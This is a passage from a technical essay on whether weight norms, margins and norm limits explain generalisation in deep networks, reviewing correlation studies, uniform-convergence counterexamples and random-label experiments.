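| Barrier to fitting | Any method that leaves as many training examples misclassified has about the same test error |
| Early stopping | Some earlier checkpoint of an ordinary run has the same test error |
| Higher effective learning rate | Ordinary training at a higher learning rate has the same test error |

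A tie with weight decay would be harder to interpret, because weight decay also keeps the weights small. It would mean that a hard limit has no special advantage, but norms could still matter.

### Norms measured after training

Most of the evidence on norms and the generalisation gap comes from networks trained without norm limits. The largest early study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), covered 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for seven settings. Each run stopped when the training loss reached about 0.01, by which point training accuracy was above 99%. The gaps still varied widely, so differences in training fit explain little of the variation.

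They then asked whether networks with larger norms had larger gaps. A rank correlation of 1 means that the network with the larger norm always has the larger gap, and −1 means that it always has the smaller one. For the second column of the table, they compared only networks that differed in a single setting, then averaged the correlations over the seven settings. This makes it harder for a measure to score well just by tracking one influential setting. A measure that tracked only depth would score 0.36 over all pairs but 0.11 on this average.

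| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed (average) | Only dropout changed | Only weight decay changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.76 | −0.07 |
| Frobenius distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.52 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

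Networks with larger values of the spectral-norm bound, which resembles that of Bartlett and colleagues, tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of the expected relationship. The same was true of distance from initialisation, including among networks trained without weight decay. The best measure in the table was sharpness, which depends on how small a change to the weights can noticeably raise the training error.

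The dropout column suggests one reason for the wrong signs. More dropout usually shrinks the gap, and in these networks it also seems to have increased the norms. A third factor such as dropout can therefore make norms and the gap move in opposite directions, even if larger norms alone would widen the gap. The negative correlations show that norms are not a general predictor of the gap, but norms could still have a causal effect on it.

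The results for weight decay are harder to reconcile with the causal claim. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the values of each setting by how well they expected them to generalise. For weight decay, this ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the gap, so weight decay (presumably the stronger values) helped even at nearly equal training loss. Yet the Frobenius norm of the weights had a correlation of only 0.12 with the gap. If weight decay helped mainly by keeping the weights small, the norm should have tracked the gap much better. Higher learning rates also went with smaller gaps (a correlation of 0.73), which makes the learning-rate explanation plausible.

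Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, judged 24 measures by their worst case because averages can hide consistent failures. They used each measure to predict which of two networks had the larger gap, when both had zero training error and differed in one setting. They made 1.6 million such predictions on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Every measure predicted the wrong direction with every random seed for at least one change of setting.

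Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. But in the earlier study, distance from initialisation and the spectral-norm bound were strongly misleading for the learning rate, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.67. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and the later ones did not, so the relation between norms and the gap may depend on other training choices. Changes in width were a poor test of any measure, because only 328 of 4,000 such comparisons remained after Dziugaite and colleagues discarded those in which noise could explain the difference in gap.

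### The same predictions with different norms

Dziugaite and colleagues use a support vector machine to explain why a norm can predict the gap without causing it. This linear classifier has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. A short vector means that the classes are far apart, and a standard bound on the test error grows with the vector's length. But multiplying the finished vector by 10 makes the bound ten times larger without changing any prediction, so the length is informative only because training chose the shortest vector that meets the score requirement.

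In neural networks with normalisation layers, the norms can also change without changing the function the network computes. *Position* proves that training with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay produces the same function at every step as a matched run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay varies. The norms in the second run can be orders of magnitude larger.

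Ordinary changes to the training recipe can have a similar effect. The path norm had the best record of the norms in the table, but when *Position* varied the optimiser for a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, with the smallest training sets, the norm was about 100,000 with stochastic gradient descent and about 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back to 100,000 or more. The test error barely changed. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training image, rising with Adam and falling with gradient descent, both at a learning rate of 0.01.

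Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that any bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network must sometimes be far off. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, a network that can learn any labelling of them, and 50 training examples. At least 50 inputs are unseen. If their true labels all agree with the network, its error is 0. If coin flips decide those labels, its error is around 25% or more. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound is also the same, and it must be off by at least about 12.5 points in one of them.

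The general result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of networks can label in every possible way. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, any such estimate is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of learning algorithm and data distribution. Gastpar and colleagues say this result applies to bounds based on spectral norms, although they acknowledge that other researchers disagree. Tight bounds are possible only with assumptions about the data or the training method.

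Limiting the Lipschitz constants of a plain ReLU chain is not enough to avoid this result. Rescaling can bring any such network within the limit without changing its decision boundary, so the VC dimension stays the same. The limit helps only with a further assumption, for example that some permitted network classifies nearly the whole population with a wide margin.

### Width and the amount of data

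A clear advantage of distance from initialisation over the size of the weights is that it need not grow with the network's width. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, and the distance mostly stayed constant or fell as width increased. The size of the weights grows with width even before training. With a standard random initialisation, the Frobenius norm of a hidden layer's weight matrix is about the square root of the width, or 32 for 1,024 units and 64 for 4,096.

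An untrained network has almost no generalisation gap, however wide it is, because its weights do not depend on the training examples. A measure that rises with width in untrained networks therefore reflects something other than overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, for networks without nonlinearities, limiting the distance from initialisation bounds the Rademacher complexity independently of width, although the bound can grow exponentially with depth. They left the ReLU case open.

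Distance does much worse when the amount of data changes. In a second paper, *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained fully connected networks on MNIST until the networks classified 99% of the training images by a margin of at least 10. The table shows the approximate changes in the results with 16 times as much data, calculated from the growth rates they report.

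| Quantity | Change with 16 times as much data |
|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | 3.0 times larger |
| Product of spectral norms | 16 times larger |
| Capacity bounds | 6.6 times larger |
| Test error | 3.3 times smaller |

The capacity bounds, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, divide by a factor that grows with the number of examples, but the norms grew faster than this factor. Distance also grew with the amount of data under a squared loss, which can be minimised without ever-larger scores.

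These runs processed one image at a time. With batches of 32, the bounds did fall as the training set grew, but only about half as fast as the test error on a logarithmic scale. With 16,384 training images and a stopping rule that held the training fit fixed, smaller batches gave slightly lower test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold. The networks with larger norms therefore generalised slightly better. The noisier updates from smaller batches probably increase the norms while improving generalisation for another reason.

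### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, the practice of bounding the gap for every function in a set at once. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal, which points in opposite directions for the two classes, and a long list of random numbers unrelated to the class. The weights start at zero, and training adds each input to them, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, with the signal counted in proportion to its strength.

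Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and each input contains 1,024,000 random numbers. The table shows the score in their construction, multiplied by the label so that a positive value is correct. The random part varies by about 1 from one example to the next.

| Example | From the signal | From the random numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
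| Training example with its random numbers reversed in sign | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier has a test error of about 0.003%. Training examples score much higher than new ones because the weights contain a copy of each training example's random numbers. If we reverse the signs of those numbers in the training examples but keep the signal and the label, the copy counts against the correct answer, and the classifier gets all 1,000 altered examples wrong.

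The reversed training set is as likely to occur as the original, because the random numbers are symmetric around zero. A uniform bound must hold for nearly all training sets and, on each of them, for every function it covers. It can exclude a small share of training sets, but they must be the same ones for every function, so it cannot exclude every function's reversed set. The bound must therefore allow a difference of almost 100 percentage points between the error on a sample and the error on the population. The same is true if the bound covers only the functions that training produces, even though nearly all of them have a tiny test error.

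A radial norm limit would not help either, because it would multiply all the weights by the same factor, which changes no prediction. The standard norm-based bound for linear classifiers depends on the norm divided by the margin, and both would shrink by the same factor. In this example that bound is about 2, however many training examples there are.

A limit that changed the direction of the weights could behave differently. Nagarajan and Kolter say that their results do not rule out useful uniform bounds when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their proof also concerns bounds that, like those from existing methods, limit the difference between training and population error in both directions.

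The same thing can happen in a trained ReLU network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, with radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network's test error fell steadily as the training set grew, but even with about 60,000 training points it misclassified the whole altered set.

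### Limits as interventions

Most of this criticism concerns norms that training was free to change. But Graf and colleagues set their limits before training, which is an intervention. If an experiment holds everything except the limit fixed, including dropout and batch size, and finds a lower test error over enough repeated runs, then the limit caused the improvement. The wrong signs that Jiang and colleagues found do not count against such a result.

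However, the intervention changes more than the norms, because projection also affects the optimiser. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar problem with adding a norm to the loss as a penalty. The penalty can make optimisation harder, and experimenters cannot remove the optimiser's own bias towards certain solutions. If ordinary training already tends to produce small norms, a limit might not improve test error even if small norms are why the network generalises.

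The theory cannot supply this missing step in the argument while its bounds are vacuous. Graf and colleagues' capacity values, both with and without norm limits, are compatible with a generalisation gap of any size, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the limits to shrink the gap.

Experiments with random labels can check a consequence of any useful bound. With random labels and ten classes, every network is wrong on about 90% of new examples. If a bound guaranteed that population error exceeds the training ramp loss by at most 50 points, no permitted network could have a ramp loss much below 40% on random labels. So if the permitted networks can fit random labels with wide margins, their bound must be large.

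### Random labels

The 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random CIFAR-100 labels in *Pay attention to your loss* had just two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a normalised output layer. Any classifier is wrong about 99% of the time on new images with random labels, so the network's generalisation gap was about 99 points. According to the paper, such a network can behave much like a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training image.

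In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022), Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues tested norms and margins more directly. They rescaled every layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after each update, and used a squared loss that pushes the margin of every training example towards a chosen target. The normalised margin is a network's margin divided by its norms. According to the theory of Bartlett and colleagues, networks with wider normalised margins should have smaller generalisation gaps.

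They trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images with either true or random labels. Without weight constraints, the normalised margins were wider for true labels, as Bartlett and colleagues had found, even though the target was 10 for random labels and 1 for true ones. With fixed norms and a target of 100 for random labels, the network trained on random labels had the wider normalised margins, but its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for true labels.

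In another experiment, Farhang and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same 500 correctly labelled images. One network in each pair was also trained to fit 1,000 images with random labels. The two networks had very similar normalised margins on the 500 shared images but very different test accuracies. A uniform bound based on those margins would be about the same for both networks, so it would have to be large enough to hold for the worse one. This helps explain why such bounds are loose for ordinarily trained networks.

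The training method also affected test accuracy when norms and margins were the same. Using only five training images, Farhang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fitted the images, then trained a second network by gradient descent to match its margins. Across 1,000 such pairs at each width, average test accuracy differed between the two methods.

The study also contains the best direct evidence for the causal claim. In a standard training setup with true labels, changing the normalised margin changed the test error, and the two tracked each other closely. Averaging the predictions of many networks with small normalised margins reduced their test error, so part of the harm came from errors that differed between networks. Normalised margins can therefore affect generalisation in ordinary training, but they do not determine it. A norm limit does not guarantee wider normalised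 margins, because the unnormalised margins may shrink along with the norms.

Limiting a network's distance from initialisation is a more plausible way to block memorisation. In their first paper, Nagarajan and Kolter found that networks moved further from initialisation when more of the training labels were wrong, especially with large training sets. A suitable distance limit might therefore allow a network to fit the true pattern but not the wrong labels. Training error would then rise because the wrong labels were not fitted, and generalisation would improve.

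The random-label test by Graf and colleagues cannot confirm this, because their norm-limited ResNet18s could not fully fit the true labels either. A better test would corrupt some of the labels and measure training error separately on the correct and wrong labels. If the limit mainly blocks memorisation, error should rise first on the wrong labels as the limit tightens. None of the experiments with limits described so far reports these two errors separately.

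### Comparisons at equal training fit

A few of the earlier results come close to a comparison at equal training error, and they conflict. In Graf and colleagues' 11-layer network, limits changed neither training nor test error on CIFAR-10. In two of Farnia and colleagues' networks, a ResNet with ordinary training and a small network with adversarial training, a spectral limit raised test accuracy without changing training accuracy.

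A barrier to fitting does not easily explain these two improvements, but a change in optimisation could. The networks involved had no batch normalisation, so the usual argument about effective learning rates does not apply directly. It applies better to the results of Gouk and colleagues, whose limits helped much more with batch normalisation than without it.

Comparisons with weight decay are less informative because the training fit differed. When Farnia and colleagues trained AlexNet with projected gradients, the spectral limit gave higher training and held-out accuracy than weight decay, so it did not act simply as stronger weight decay. But weaker weight decay that matched the limit's training accuracy might have narrowed the difference in held-out accuracy.

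None of the experiments described so far compares a hard limit with early stopping or tuned weight decay at the same training error. The comparison with early stopping would take little extra computation, since an ordinary run passes through many levels of training error on its way to zero. One would save checkpoints from that run, pick the one whose training error matches that of the limited network, and compare test errors over several seeds. Runs at higher learning rates, matched in the same way, would test the remaining explanation.

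Matching networks on training loss takes more care, because a norm limit can raise the loss just by making the scores small. Dividing each network's scores by the temperature that minimises its training loss would remove this effect of scale without changing the predicted classes.
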